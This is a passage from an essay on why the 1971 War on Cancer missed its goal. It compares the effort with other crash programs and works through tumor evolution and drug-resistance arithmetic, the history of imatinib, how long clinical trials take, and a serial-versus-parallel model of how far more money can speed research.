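The largest unplanned benefit may have been to people with AIDS. Doctors reported the first cases in 1981, researchers identified HIV in 1983, and the first drug against it, AZT, was available in 1987. HIV is a retrovirus, and AZT works by blocking its reverse transcriptase. Chemists had first made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer drug. Casadevall and Fang credit earlier spending on cancer research with making such rapid progress possible. Some of that research predates the Act, so the War on Cancer deserves only part of the credit, but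 doctors probably would not have had a drug within six years of the first reported cases without the retrovirus research of the 1970s.

Critics at the time said the cancer program was being funded at the expense of basic science. The Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria said this on NBC television in 1974, and The Cancer Letter reported that members of the National Cancer Advisory Board at least partly agreed. Rettig's budget figures partly support the critics. Between fiscal 1971 and 1976, the NCI's share of NIH research money rose from 20 to 35 percent. The budget of the institute that funded most general biology went from $160 million to $187 million, which was a cut of about 17 percent after inflation. Apart from the cancer and heart institutes, the NIH barely kept up with inflation.

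Some of the molecular biology that DeVita counted would therefore probably have gone ahead anyway, funded by another institute. But total NIH research funding still grew by about a third after inflation, so the Act did more than shift money between institutes.

If this reply is right, the missing knowledge explains why a cure by 1976 was hopeless, but it doesn't show that the extra effort was wasted. Some of that effort went into acquiring the knowledge, and if it led to the discovery of oncogenes sooner, it could also have led to the drugs based on them sooner.

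### What other crash programs knew at the start

Casadevall and Fang compare the War on Cancer with large projects that succeeded and conclude that the main difference was how well scientists understood the underlying problem. The table extends their comparison to Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines.

| Project | Known at launch | Still to do | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
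| Manhattan Project, 1942 | How nuclear fission releases energy | Produce enough fuel and design a bomb | An explosion |
| Apollo, 1961 | The laws of motion and how to build large rockets | Build and fly the spacecraft | Astronauts back from the Moon alive |
| Human Genome Project, 1990 | The structure of DNA and how to read it | Read it faster and more cheaply | The finished sequence |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | The virus, its genome and which of its proteins to target | Test the vaccines and produce them in bulk | Fewer cases among the vaccinated |
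| Virus Cancer Program, 1964 | That viruses cause cancer in animals | Find a human cancer virus, then make a vaccine | A vaccine that prevents cancer |
| War on Cancer, 1971 | Some causes, and treatments for some cancers | Find out how cells become cancerous, then treat over 100 diseases | None agreed |

The successful projects met surprises even though their scientists understood the mechanism. When the US Army took over the bomb project in 1942, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and in 1944 the designers found that their simplest plutonium bomb would not work. But physicists could calculate which alternatives might work, so the failure delayed them by months. When a candidate cancer virus turned out to come from a mouse, virologists had no similar way to calculate where to look next.

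Warp Speed is the most revealing comparison because its managers used the same strategy as Baker. They paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and had results from large clinical trials within six months of the launch. But they were unsure only whether a particular product would work against a known virus, whereas Baker did not know whether the virus he was looking for existed. Preparing later stages early saves time if the earlier stages are likely to produce roughly what people expect. Otherwise, the preparations may be for the wrong thing.

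These cases suggest four questions that anyone could ask before a crash program starts, whether its goal is a vaccine or AGI. Do researchers know the mechanism? Can a single test settle whether they have succeeded? Can they divide the work into parts that teams can complete separately? And do they find out quickly when something has failed?

Apollo passes all four. *How Blue is the Sky?*, a critique of large brain-research projects, cites the astronauts' safe return as the kind of clear test those projects lack. NASA's contractors could build the rocket and the lander at the same time because engineers had specified how the two would fit together. A faulty engine usually failed on the test stand.

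Cancer research as a whole did badly on these checks in 1971, but childhood leukemia did much better. Doctors didn't know its mechanism, but they had a clear test of whether treatment had worked, which was whether the cancer cells had gone and stayed away. They could also study the disease separately from other cancers, and blood and marrow samples showed within weeks whether a drug was working. They could therefore improve treatment by trial and error, which was much harder with a tumor deep in the body that might take years to return. Quick feedback seems to have partly made up for the missing theory. Progress was still slow by the standards of a crash program, as regular cures came about two decades after Farber's first remissions.

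Weber instead thinks cancer research fell short because nobody organized it like the Manhattan Project or MIT's wartime radar laboratory, with a practical goal and a tight timetable. He is probably right that too many promising findings never reach patients, and better organization could help with that. But most of his successful examples are projects whose scientific principles were already clear, so they can't show that organization would have been enough without that knowledge. The Virus Cancer Program had charts, contracts and a practical goal, but these did not make up for its scientists not knowing which virus to look for. Weber also wants more money for individual scientists to pursue their own ideas.

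The four checks are weakened by coming from a handful of projects whose results everyone already knows, because a problem is easy to call "engineering" after someone has solved it. A polio vaccine looked uncertain to many experts shortly before one succeeded. Passing the checks also makes a date more believable without guaranteeing it. Scientists had identified HIV by 1983 and had a clear test for a vaccine, but forty years later they still had none that worked well enough to license.

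People could have applied most of them to cancer at the time, and Surgeon General Steinfeld's warning to the Senate shows that some were thinking this way. Wade ended his article of 24 December 1971 by calling the virus program a gamble that cancer would have a short-term solution, and reported that many biologists wanted a longer view. A virologist close to the program told him that its leaders could not take a longer view because they had tried so hard to persuade Congress that "everything was ready".

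## Was cancer a harder problem than its researchers believed?

Another explanation for the missed deadline is that cancer would have been very hard to cure even if scientists had understood it in 1971. A biologist who can list every mutated gene in a tumor may still have no drug that kills all its cells and spares the patient.

Three months after the bicentennial, the pathologist Peter Nowell set out much of this case in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (1976). He argued that because tumors evolve, each patient's cancer might need its own therapy, and even that could fail if a resistant line of cells took over.

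### What makes cancer hard to cure

Doctors usually count more than 100 cancers by organ and cell type, but this understates the number of separate problems. Tumors that grow in the same organ and look alike under a microscope can depend on different genes. The drug gefitinib works against lung tumors with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and crizotinib works against those in which two other genes have fused. Most lung cancer patients have neither change, so neither drug helps them much.

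A single tumor is also genetically diverse. In Nowell's model, it begins when one cell acquires a change that lets it outgrow its neighbors. Its descendants make more genetic errors than normal cells do, so new variants keep appearing. Most die, but occasionally one grows faster or survives better than the rest, and its descendants take over. After many rounds, tumors that started in similar ways differ in their chromosomes and weaknesses. Treatment is another form of selection, because it kills the vulnerable cells and leaves room for the others. Nowell added that radiation and chemotherapy may speed up the process because they cause mutations.

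By the time doctors find a tumor, most of its growth is over. A cubic centimeter of tumor contains about a billion cells. If no cells died, a single cell took 30 doublings to reach that size, and ten more would bring the tumor to a trillion cells, or about a kilogram. Havas and colleagues cite an estimate that colon cancer takes about 28 years to develop from normal tissue. Long before anyone notices the tumor, some of its cells may have moved to other organs, where a surgeon cannot find them all. Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, counted the metastases visible on scans of 22 patients with advanced melanoma, pancreatic cancer or colorectal cancer, and found that half of the patients had more than ten.

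Cancer cells also resemble healthy cells much more than bacteria do. Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls, which human cells do not have. The Panel of Consultants had compared cancer drugs with the early drugs against infection, but the comparison fails because of this difference. Most of the older cancer drugs attack dividing cells, including healthy ones in the bone marrow and gut, so the dose depends on how much damage the patient can stand.

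Even some very successful drugs do not distinguish cancer from healthy tissue. Rituximab, an antibody for treating lymphoma, attaches to a protein on the surface of all B cells, a type of white blood cell, whether or not they are cancerous. Doctors can use it because people can live for months with hardly any B cells, but they could not treat liver cancer with a drug that killed all liver cells, because patients need a working liver to survive.

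### The arithmetic of resistance

At the end of the 1970s, the Canadian researchers James Goldie and Andrew Coldman put the problem of drug resistance into numbers. They proposed that resistant cells arise by chance mutation while a tumor is growing, before the patient has taken any drug. The chance that a tumor contains no resistant cell is then

*P* = *e*^(−*αN*)

where *N* is the number of cells and *α* is the chance that a cell division produces a resistant cell. It takes about *N* divisions to grow *N* cells. Each division has a chance of 1 − *α* of producing no resistant cell, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − *α*)^*N*, which is almost exactly *e*^(−*αN*). *Mechanisms of Drug Resistance in Veterinary Oncology*, a review that concentrates on lymphoma in dogs, gives an example with one mutation per million divisions. A tumor of one cubic millimeter, about a million cells, then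 has a better than 60 percent chance of containing a resistant cell.

The rate in the table is lower, at one in ten million. The third row is for the smallest tumor that Bozic and colleagues assumed a scan could detect.

| Cells in the tumor | Approximate volume | Expected resistance mutations | Chance that no cell resists the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 cubic millimeter | 0.1 | 90% |
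| 10 million | 10 cubic millimeters | 1 | 37% |
| 63 million | 63 cubic millimeters | 6.3 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 cubic centimeter | 100 | Effectively zero |

When the tumor is just large enough to see, a single drug has about one chance in 500 of meeting no resistance.

In a tumor of a billion cells, about 100 separate mutations have each produced a resistant cell. The total number of resistant cells is higher because some of those mutations happened early and the cells have since multiplied. Bozic and colleagues' formula gives an average of about 2,000. A drug could kill all the others, and the tumor might disappear from the scan, but it could grow back from those 2,000.

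Suppose the patient also takes a second drug, which a cell can resist only through a different mutation, again with a chance of one in ten million. The chance of a cell having both mutations is one in 100 trillion, so about one in 100,000 tumors of a billion cells would contain a cell that can survive both drugs.

That figure is a minimum because it ignores the descendants of cells that already resist one drug, any of which can acquire the second mutation. Counting them raises the expected number to about 0.004. Real tumors also lose cells almost as fast as they make them. Bozic and colleagues estimated from melanoma patients that about 13 cells die for every 14 new ones, so a tumor of a billion cells has gone through about 14 billion divisions, each of which could have produced a mutation. With that much turnover, the expected number is about 0.6.

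The average of 0.6 doubly resistant cells per tumor overstates the typical risk, because a few tumors have many such cells and most have none. In simulations with a similar mutation rate, two drugs given together eradicated more than 99 percent of tumors of a billion cells. The same two drugs given one after the other always failed, because cells that resisted the first drug kept multiplying until some also resisted the second. *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* reports simulations in which even a combination of weaker drugs did better than a well-timed sequence of much stronger ones, provided that no single mutation protected against both.

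Based on their model, Goldie and Coldman advised doctors to treat early, while the tumor is small. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* explains that they also advised alternating drugs rapidly if patients cannot tolerate several at once, so that no resistant group of cells has time to grow large.

### Where combinations worked

*Therapy's Shadow*, a history of research on resistance, concludes that Goldie and Coldman mostly justified the drug combinations doctors were already using. In 1952 the leukemia researcher Lloyd Law had made the argument about multiplying probabilities, inspired by the drug combinations that cured tuberculosis. In the 1960s Emil Freireich and Emil Frei used a related calculation to design a four-drug treatment for childhood leukemia and correctly predicted that it would produce the first cures.

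In *Drug independence and the curability of cancer by combination chemotherapy*, Pomeroy, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) reconstruct the reasoning behind combination chemotherapy. A child with acute leukemia had about a trillion cancer cells, so a cure required cutting the number tenfold 12 times. A typical drug made about two of these cuts, with wide variation between patients. If the drugs work independently, their cuts add up. On those figures, four drugs would cure roughly one child in six, six would cure half, and eight would cure three-quarters. Pomeroy and colleagues' simulation closely matched the cure rates in trials from 1948 to 1988. They left out a good deal, including the separate treatment of the brain, and already knew the results they were trying to match. Still, the match suggests that doctors cured childhood leukemia mainly by adding more drugs that each worked well.

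A laboratory experiment on another curable cancer supports the same idea. In *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, Palmer, Chidley and Sorger (2019) studied R-CHOP, a five-drug treatment that often cures an aggressive lymphoma. They caused random mutations in lymphoma cells, gave each of a million mutated cells its own DNA label, and let them multiply into separate families. Then they treated batches of the cells with one drug at a time. Four of the drugs killed cells in the dish, and between 2,000 and 13,000 families resisted each of these. Only 30 to 300 families resisted any given pair, at most 10 resisted any three, and none resisted all four, which is close to what multiplying the separate chances would give. The drugs did not strengthen one another, and some even interfered with each other, so the treatment seems to work because cells that survive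 one drug rarely survive the rest.

Methotrexate alone can cure choriocarcinoma, a cancer that grows from the placenta and was the first solid tumor cured with drugs (Chabner and Roberts, 2005, *Chemotherapy and the war on cancer*). By Goldie and Coldman's arithmetic, a single drug should almost never cure a tumor large enough to see. One possible reason it can here is that the tumor carries genes from the father, which may help the mother's immune system recognize and destroy the cells that the drug leaves behind.

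### Why most solid tumors are different

The arithmetic assumes that each drug kills nearly every cell without a mutation that makes it resistant. Doctors have few drugs that effective against most advanced solid tumors. Together, two drugs that each kill 99 percent of cells leave one in 10,000 alive, while two that each kill half leave a quarter. The four-drug combination FOLFIRINOX, for example, extends the lives of patients with advanced pancreatic cancer by only a few months. Pomeroy and colleagues argue that many combinations for solid tumors help mainly by giving each patient several chances of receiving one drug that works.

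The calculation also assumes that no single mutation defeats both drugs. Cancer cells have protein pumps that push out many different chemicals, and a cell that makes more of them can survive several drugs at once. If one cell in a thousand resists each drug, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, one in a million resists both. If the two have a correlation of just 10 percent, about one cell in 10,000 resists both, a hundred times as many.

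Bozic and colleagues applied their model to the 22 patients whose metastases they had counted. If no single mutation could make a cell resistant to both drugs, two drugs had at least a 70 percent chance of eradicating every tumor in each patient, and a better than 95 percent chance in eight of them. If even one such mutation was possible, the drugs were practically certain to fail in 19 patients and likely to fail in the other three. Adding a third drug does not help if the same mutation also gives resistance to it. Komarova, Katouli and Wodarz (2009), in *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy*, reached a similar conclusion about the drugs then available for chronic myeloid leukemia.

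Some drug pairs avoid the problem. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a 2026 review for clinicians, gives the example of trastuzumab and pertuzumab. These drugs attach to different parts of the same protein on breast cancer cells, so a cell needs separate changes to escape each one.

Larger tumors need more drugs because they are likely to contain more resistant cells. Among a trillion cancer cells, the expected number that resist two independent drugs is about 8 even if no cells die, and more than 1,000 with the cell turnover seen in melanoma. Adding a third independent drug would bring the expected number below one. But size alone cannot explain why solid tumors are so hard to cure, because a child with acute leukemia has more cancer cells than any of the 22 patients had in their visible tumors.

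The number of cells that can regrow the cancer may matter more. If only one cell in a thousand can regrow it, as seems to be true of chronic myeloid leukemia, resistance is about a thousandth as likely to develop. In solid tumors the share is usually above 5 percent, and in some it is close to 100 percent.

Adding drugs also adds side effects. The first four-drug treatment for childhood leukemia was nearly lethal, and making later versions tolerable took years. If doctors lower the doses to make room for another drug, each one kills fewer cells. Extra drugs may not help even when patients can take them. Before rituximab, lymphoma trials found that combinations of six to eight drugs worked no better than a standard four-drug treatment, probably because cells that survived the first four could also survive the others.

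Some cancer cells survive long treatment without any mutation by entering a drug-tolerant state, and some of these later give rise to permanently resistant cells, according to *Cross-Resistance Among Sequential Cancer Therapeutics*. Goldie and Coldman's formula does not count these cells, so it is probably too optimistic for many tumors.

### What happened once researchers knew the genes

Scientists found the first genes that drive cancer in the 1970s and 1980s. The drugs that followed shrank many tumors but seldom cured advanced ones. This suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle, since cures should otherwise have come fairly soon after those discoveries.

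Chronic myeloid leukemia is the best example of how much knowing a cancer's cause can help. Between 85 and 90 percent of typical patients have the same abnormality, the Philadelphia chromosome, which Nowell suspected in 1976 of starting the disease. The abnormality fuses two genes into one that makes an overactive enzyme. Drugs that block this enzyme, the first of which was imatinib, now control the disease. Most patients have to keep taking one of them, and the disease returns in about half of those who stop after years of deep remission.

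Chronic myeloid leukemia is unusually treatable because doctors usually find it during an early phase that lasts for years, while one genetic change still drives almost all of the cancer cells. Nowell placed it near the start of his evolutionary sequence and common solid tumors near the end. Without treatment, the leukemia cells acquire further chromosome changes and the disease becomes acute. Imatinib targets the enzyme produced by the original genetic change in both phases, but patients treated in the acute phase usually relapse within months. Doctors know the original cause equally well in both phases, so the difference in outcome is strong evidence that a cancer's evolution can make a drug fail even when its target is well understood.

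Melanoma is more typical of solid tumors. In 2002 researchers found that about half of melanomas have a mutation in a gene called BRAF, and by 2011 doctors had a drug, vemurafenib, that blocks the resulting protein. The discovery had led to a treatment in nine years, which is quick for drug development. Bozic and colleagues followed 68 tumors in 20 patients who took vemurafenib, and the typical tumor shrank by about 3 percent a day. A few patients' tumors disappeared from their scans. But in most patients with solid tumors who take a targeted drug like this, the cancer becomes resistant within months. About 50 different mutations can make a cell resistant to a typical targeted drug.

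For other genes, finding the target did not quickly lead to a drug. The cancer gene that researchers found in a human bladder tumor in 1982 belongs to a family called RAS, whose members drive many lung, colon and pancreatic cancers. RAS proteins are so smooth that chemists struggled for decades to find a place where a drug could attach. The first drug against one of them, sotorasib, reached patients in 2021. In a lung cancer trial, it held the disease back for a median of 5.6 months, compared with 4.5 months for chemotherapy, but patients who took it did not live longer than those given chemotherapy. Newer drugs that block more forms of RAS have looked better in early trials against pancreatic cancer.

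Immunotherapy has done more to challenge the idea that advanced solid tumors are inherently incurable. Tumors often carry proteins that switch off T cells, the immune cells that would otherwise attack them. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors keep the T cells switched on. In CheckMate 067, a trial of two such drugs in advanced melanoma, after two years the cancer had not progressed in 12 percent of patients on ipilimumab, 37 percent on nivolumab and 41.5 percent on both. After ten years, 43 percent of the patients who took both drugs were alive. Before these drugs, patients with advanced melanoma typically lived less than a year.

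Nowell had named immunotherapy as a leading candidate in 1976, because it seemed easier to produce immune cells against a particular tumor than to design a new drug for each patient. Immune cells can also multiply and adapt as the tumor changes, which a drug cannot, so Goldie and Coldman's arithmetic does not apply to them in the same way. Genetic instability can even help the patient. Tumors that cannot repair certain errors in copying DNA collect many mutations, which makes them easier for T cells to recognize. In 2025 a team at Memorial Sloan Kettering reported treating rectal cancers with this defect, none of which had reached distant organs, with a checkpoint inhibitor alone. The tumors disappeared in all 49 patients who completed treatment. But only about 5 to 10 percent of rectal cancers have this defect, and checkpoint inhibitors have done little against most pancreatic and brain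 tumors.

*What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* (Mirzayans and Murray, 2022) claims that half a century of research has extended the lives of patients with solid tumors by a few months at best. That is a fair description of many targeted drugs, but not of immunotherapy for melanoma. The paper also quotes the biologist Robert Weinberg, who wrote in 2014 that the discoveries of 1980 to 2000 had given hope that simple, logical reasoning could explain cancer. Since then, he thought, researchers had gone back to collecting more data than they could interpret.

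### Can anyone separate the two explanations?

The two explanations overlap, because researchers in an immature science do not yet know how hard their problem is. Someone who does not know that tumors evolve cannot estimate how many drugs a cure will take.

Researchers already had some warning in 1971. Law's argument about drug resistance was almost twenty years old. In 1954 Peter Armitage and Richard Doll had calculated, from the way cancer deaths rise with age, that a cell goes through six or seven successive changes before cancer appears. Anyone who put these results together could have suspected that the common cancers of old age would be much harder to treat than childhood leukemia. The advocates mistakenly treated childhood leukemia as a typical cancer that doctors had learned to treat first, when it was unusually sensitive to many drugs.

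Difficulty also depends on the available tools. Advanced melanoma looked close to incurable in 2005, and it became much more treatable because immunologists had worked out how T cells switch off. Supporters of the ignorance explanation can count this as a success and add that knowledge of the biology is still incomplete. Havas and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands why cancer risk rises so steeply with age, or why normal skin can carry many cancer-causing mutations without becoming cancerous. Until that knowledge is complete, nobody can observe how easy cancer would be to cure with it. This also makes the ignorance explanation hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on what is still unknown.

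The two explanations predict different patterns of progress. If ignorance is the main obstacle, a major discovery should improve the treatment of many cancers within a few years. If the main obstacle is the disease itself, progress should come one cancer at a time and often stall when tumors become resistant. Targeted drugs fit the second pattern. Checkpoint inhibitors partly fit the first, since one line of research led to treatments for melanoma, lung cancer, kidney cancer and several others.

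Ignorance probably explains the failure to find a cure by 1976 better than the difficulty of the disease does, since doctors then had no drugs designed around the genes that drive cancer. But most advanced solid tumors remained incurable decades after researchers had identified many of those genes, and the difficulty of the disease better explains that. This difficulty does not mean that extra money was useless, because a cancer that needs four good drugs instead of one leaves more research to fund, and different teams can look for those drugs at the same time.

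## Which steps could more money not shorten?

Ten teams can look for ten cancer drugs at the same time, but none of them can test a drug before a chemist has made it, or measure ten-year survival in less than ten years. A serial step cannot begin until an earlier one has finished, whatever the budget. If a cure needs many serial steps and each takes a fixed time, extra money will hardly bring it forward. That could explain the missed deadline even if scientists had understood cancer well in 1971.

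Steps that must happen in order can sometimes still be shortened. Chemists cannot design a drug against an enzyme nobody has found, but once somebody finds it, more chemists may design the drug sooner. Only steps that also take a fixed time set a minimum length for the whole project.

### Imatinib, from 1960 to 2001

Imatinib, which controls chronic myeloid leukemia by blocking the enzyme that drives it, reached the market 41 years after the first clue to the disease's cause. The last column of the table is a judgment, since the length of most intervals depended on more than one thing.

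| Interval | Years | What happened by the end of it | What it mainly waited on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–73 | 13 | Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had swapped pieces | An instrument |
| 1973–85 | 12 | Several groups found the fused gene, BCR-ABL, that the swap creates | Instruments and ideas |
| 1985–93 | 8 | The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy had made imatinib | An idea |
| 1993–98 | 5 | The first patients took it | Safety tests and money |
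| 1998–2001 | 3 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it | Patients |

The first clue came partly by luck. Nowell (2007), in *Discovery of the Philadelphia chromosome*, recalls rinsing leukemia cells in tap water before staining them, which happened to swell the cells so that their chromosomes could be counted. Nowell knew nothing about chromosomes and found nobody on campus who studied human ones, but eventually met David Hungerford, a graduate student from another institution who did. They found the same abnormally small chromosome in seven patients.

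Researchers then had to wait for better stains. In the 1960s nobody could tell individual human chromosomes apart or see where the missing piece had gone. New stains in the 1970s gave each chromosome its own pattern of bands, and in 1973 Rowley used them to show that chromosomes 9 and 22 had exchanged pieces. More money for leukemia research in 1965 would mostly have bought more pictures of the same small chromosome. Money for better stains might have helped, but most investigators at the time did not think mutations caused tumors, so they had little reason to prioritize better stains.

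Finding the gene required gene cloning, a technique from the mid-1970s, and work on a mouse leukemia virus isolated in 1970. The virus's cancer gene proved to be a copy of a normal gene that humans carry on chromosome 9. The virus research could proceed independently of the chromosome research, and scientists connected the two in 1982. The National Cancer Act helped pay for work on animal tumor viruses, so the search for the gene is the step that the War on Cancer most plausibly shortened. According to *Proof of Concept to Clinical Confirmation*, experiments in mice proved in 1990 that the fused gene could cause the disease.

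Ciba-Geigy had begun looking for drugs against this family of enzymes, the tyrosine kinases, in 1986. Lydon (2009), who took part in the search, describes it in *Attacking cancer at its foundation*. Skeptics argued that a drug could never single out one kinase, because all kinases bind ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, at a similar site. The team's early compounds acted mostly on a different kinase. The family of chemicals that eventually worked came from colleagues who were screening anti-inflammatory molecules for activity against another enzyme. The chemists then found that adding one small chemical group abolished the unwanted activity and strengthened the effect on the leukemia enzyme. More chemists might have found the drug sooner, but nobody knew in advance which chemicals to start from.

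The delays after 1993 had more ordinary causes. The company first planned to give imatinib by infusion, but the drug formed solid particles as it entered the blood. Then dogs showed liver and kidney damage, so the company did more studies in rats and monkeys. Marketing staff doubted that a drug for such a rare disease would earn back its cost, and a merger in 1997 caused another delay. Brian Druker, an Oregon oncologist who had shown that imatinib killed leukemia cells and spared normal ones, lobbied the company to continue. A sponsor with more money and less concern for profit could probably have saved a year or two.

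The first clinical trial began in June 1998, and part of its schedule was fixed. According to the Lasker Foundation (2009), which gives medical research prizes, each of three hospitals started one patient a month. The next three patients got a higher dose only if the previous ones had no severe side effects. Doctors reached effective doses after about six months, and white blood cell counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001 after a review of less than three months, which OncLive's *Making Oncology History* calls a record.

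So 38 of the 41 years passed before any patient took imatinib. In this case discovery was the slow part, and clinical trials added little time. But imatinib is one very successful drug, and its history looks like a chain of five steps only in hindsight. Nobody in 1960 could have listed the remaining steps or estimated how long each would take.

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which prevents most cervical cancer, took 23 years. German virologists found the most dangerous strain in cervical tumors in 1983. The virus is hard to grow in a laboratory, so a vaccine had to wait until someone thought of using genetic engineering to make empty virus shells. Researchers in Australia managed this in 1991. Developing a product and testing it in people took most of the remaining 15 years. Testing was a much larger part of the total than for imatinib, and it would have taken longer if regulators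 had required evidence of fewer cancers, which usually appear a decade or more after infection.

### Waiting to see who survives

A doctor can count blood cells within weeks, but most cancer trials have to show that patients live longer, which can take years. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in the same journal in 2011. One tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread widely, followed them for a median of 12.8 months, and took three years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate. Because these men lived much longer, it followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in all. A company paid for the short trial and the NCI paid for the long one.

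More money can somewhat shorten the wait for a trial's results by paying for more patients, because the trial needs enough deaths to compare. If it needs 100 deaths and 5 percent of patients die each year, it will take more than four years with 500 patients but only one with 2,000. A larger trial costs more, however, and enough patients are hard to find when the cancer is rare. Adding patients also cannot reveal a benefit in the first year if it appears only in the eighth. The wait is longest in prevention trials, because healthy people may take decades to develop the cancer that the drug is supposed to prevent.

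Long trials also make companies less willing to fund some research. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they begin testing a drug in people. An 18-year trial would use up nearly all of that time, although the law can restore up to five years. Managers who care mainly about the next few years have another reason to avoid projects that need such long trials.

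To see whether this matters, Budish and colleagues used the NCI's registry of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 to count the trials open to each of 201 patient groups, defined by type of cancer and how far it had spread. They compared these counts with each group's five-year survival rate, which roughly indicates how long a trial would have to run.

| Patients or purpose | Clinical trials, 1973–2011 |
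|---|---|
| Cancer that has come back | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | 10,404 |
| Cancer still where it began | 6,083 |
| Prevention | 523 |

Each increase of ten percentage points in a group's five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. This alone does not show that long follow-up discourages researchers. Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, or their patients might want new drugs less because surgery often cures them.

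To test whether long follow-up was the obstacle, Budish and colleagues looked at leukemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted blood counts and similar measures in place of survival. Follow-up time should matter less for these cancers, and those with higher survival did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers with very low survival had about as many trials as other equally deadly cancers, which suggests blood cancers were not simply more attractive to study.

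Each additional ten percentage points of survival was associated with 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Of about 120 trials that lasted longer than 20 years and had a recorded sponsor, almost all were publicly funded. The registry names no sponsor for about half of its trials, so these comparisons are less certain than the overall count. The history of prevention drugs fits the same pattern. By 2011 the FDA had approved six products to prevent cancer, including the HPV vaccines. Four were approved based on trials that measured a substitute outcome instead of cancer or death, and public money had largely paid for the trials of the other two.

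The loss of life from long trials could be large. Budish and colleagues estimate that if trials for other cancers had been as quick as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life, with an error range of roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million. The estimate assumes that treatment of other cancers would have improved as much as treatment of blood cancers did, which is doubtful because many blood cancers are unusually sensitive to drugs. The evidence that long trials discourage research is considerably stronger than the estimate of the years of life lost.

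A larger budget is less effective than it looks, at least when companies control the money, because much of it will go to drugs for advanced cancer. Trials of these drugs are quick, but patients often gain only months.

### From new ideas to fewer deaths

After a treatment is approved, doctors still have to adopt it and patients have to live long enough to benefit. Lichtenberg (2019), in *The impact of biomedical innovation on cancer mortality*, estimates how long all this takes. Librarians label medical papers with subject headings and add new headings as new topics appear, so the share of papers about a cancer that carry recent headings roughly measures how many new ideas researchers were applying to it. Lichtenberg then checked whether survival later improved more for the cancers with more new ideas.

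Five-year survival was strongly related to the novelty of papers published 12 to 24 years earlier, but unrelated to the novelty of papers published in the previous nine years. Survival rose from 52.1 to 61.2 percent between 1994 and 2008, and Lichtenberg attributes about 70 percent of that rise to the older ideas.

The timing is more believable than the size of the effect. The same method implies that new ideas cut the rate of cancer deaths before age 80 by 38 percent, but the actual fall was 8 percent. Lichtenberg suggests that fewer people were dying of heart disease, so more lived long enough to die of cancer, but a 30-point gap is a lot for one explanation to account for. A separate study of 36 countries also supports a lag. New drugs had no measurable effect on the healthy years lost to cancer during their first four years on the market, and the clearest effect came after five to nine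 years.

If the lag is about right, ideas published between 1972 and 1977, when the NCI's budget was growing fastest, could hardly have affected survival by 1976 and would have done so mainly between 1984 and 2001. The national death rate did start to fall in the middle of that period, but smoking explains too much of the change for the timing to prove that the research contributed. A steady lag also delays the benefit of extra research without reducing it, so 1980 was too early to conclude from the death rate that the money had achieved nothing.

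New scientists also take a long time to train. In *Perspectives on the development of imatinib and the future of cancer research*, Druker recounts joining a laboratory in 1985, after medical school and hospital training, and starting his own in 1993. Someone who entered medical school in 1972 because of the War on Cancer and followed a similar path would have had their own laboratory in the late 1980s. This is only one career, and scientists without medical degrees can qualify faster. The NCI could also recruit trained scientists, as it did with virologists looking for work after polio. But this takes experts away from other fields, and their number is limited. In its first years, a sudden budget increase mostly pays for more work by existing scientists.

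Druker also describes delays that come from neither biology nor lack of money. Getting from the first plan for a clinical trial to the first patient could take two and a half years, and 30 percent of trials at most academic medical centers enrolled nobody. Universities and companies spent months negotiating who would profit from a compound before sharing it. Imatinib reached Druker's laboratory in six weeks, partly because the university did not ask for royalties.

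### How much time a bigger budget can save

A simple formula shows how fixed steps limit the benefit of extra research:

*T* = *S* + *P*/*k*

Here *T* is the total time to reach the goal. *S* is the serial time, the years a larger budget cannot shorten. *P* is the parallel time, the years the rest of the work would take at the old pace, and *k* is how many times faster that work now goes. Computer engineers call the same relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program.

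Suppose that, at the old pace, a cure needs 15 years of serial work and 10 years of parallel work. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for any cancer. Tripling the speed of the parallel work cuts its 10 years to 3.3, so the total falls from 25 years to about 18, a saving of a little over a quarter. The table gives the total for other mixtures of serial and parallel work, all of which would take 25 years at the old pace.

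| Serial years | Parallel years | Double speed | Triple speed | Ten times the speed | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 11.7 | 7 | 5 |
| 15 | 10 | 20 | 18.3 | 16 | 15 |
| 20 | 5 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 20.5 | 20 |

Doubling the speed halves the wait only if there are no serial years. When there are many, most of the possible gain comes from the first increase in effort. With 15 serial years, tripling the normal speed saves almost seven years, and going from triple to ten times the normal speed saves only about two more.

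A larger budget also may not speed up the parallel work in proportion. Even if that work had sped up 2.3-fold after 1971, matching the growth in the NCI's purchasing power, the cure in the example would have taken 19 years and arrived in 1990. It would have arrived later if each extra dollar had bought less progress than the one before.

The formula is hard to apply to a real case such as imatinib. If the three years of clinical trials were the only serial part, tripling the speed of everything else would have cut the 41 years to about 16. But if more money could not have brought the new stains or gene cloning sooner either, 28 years were serial, and the total would have fallen only to about 32. The history fits both assumptions, because nobody knows how much sooner better-funded scientists would have invented those techniques.

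### Can the fixed steps shrink?

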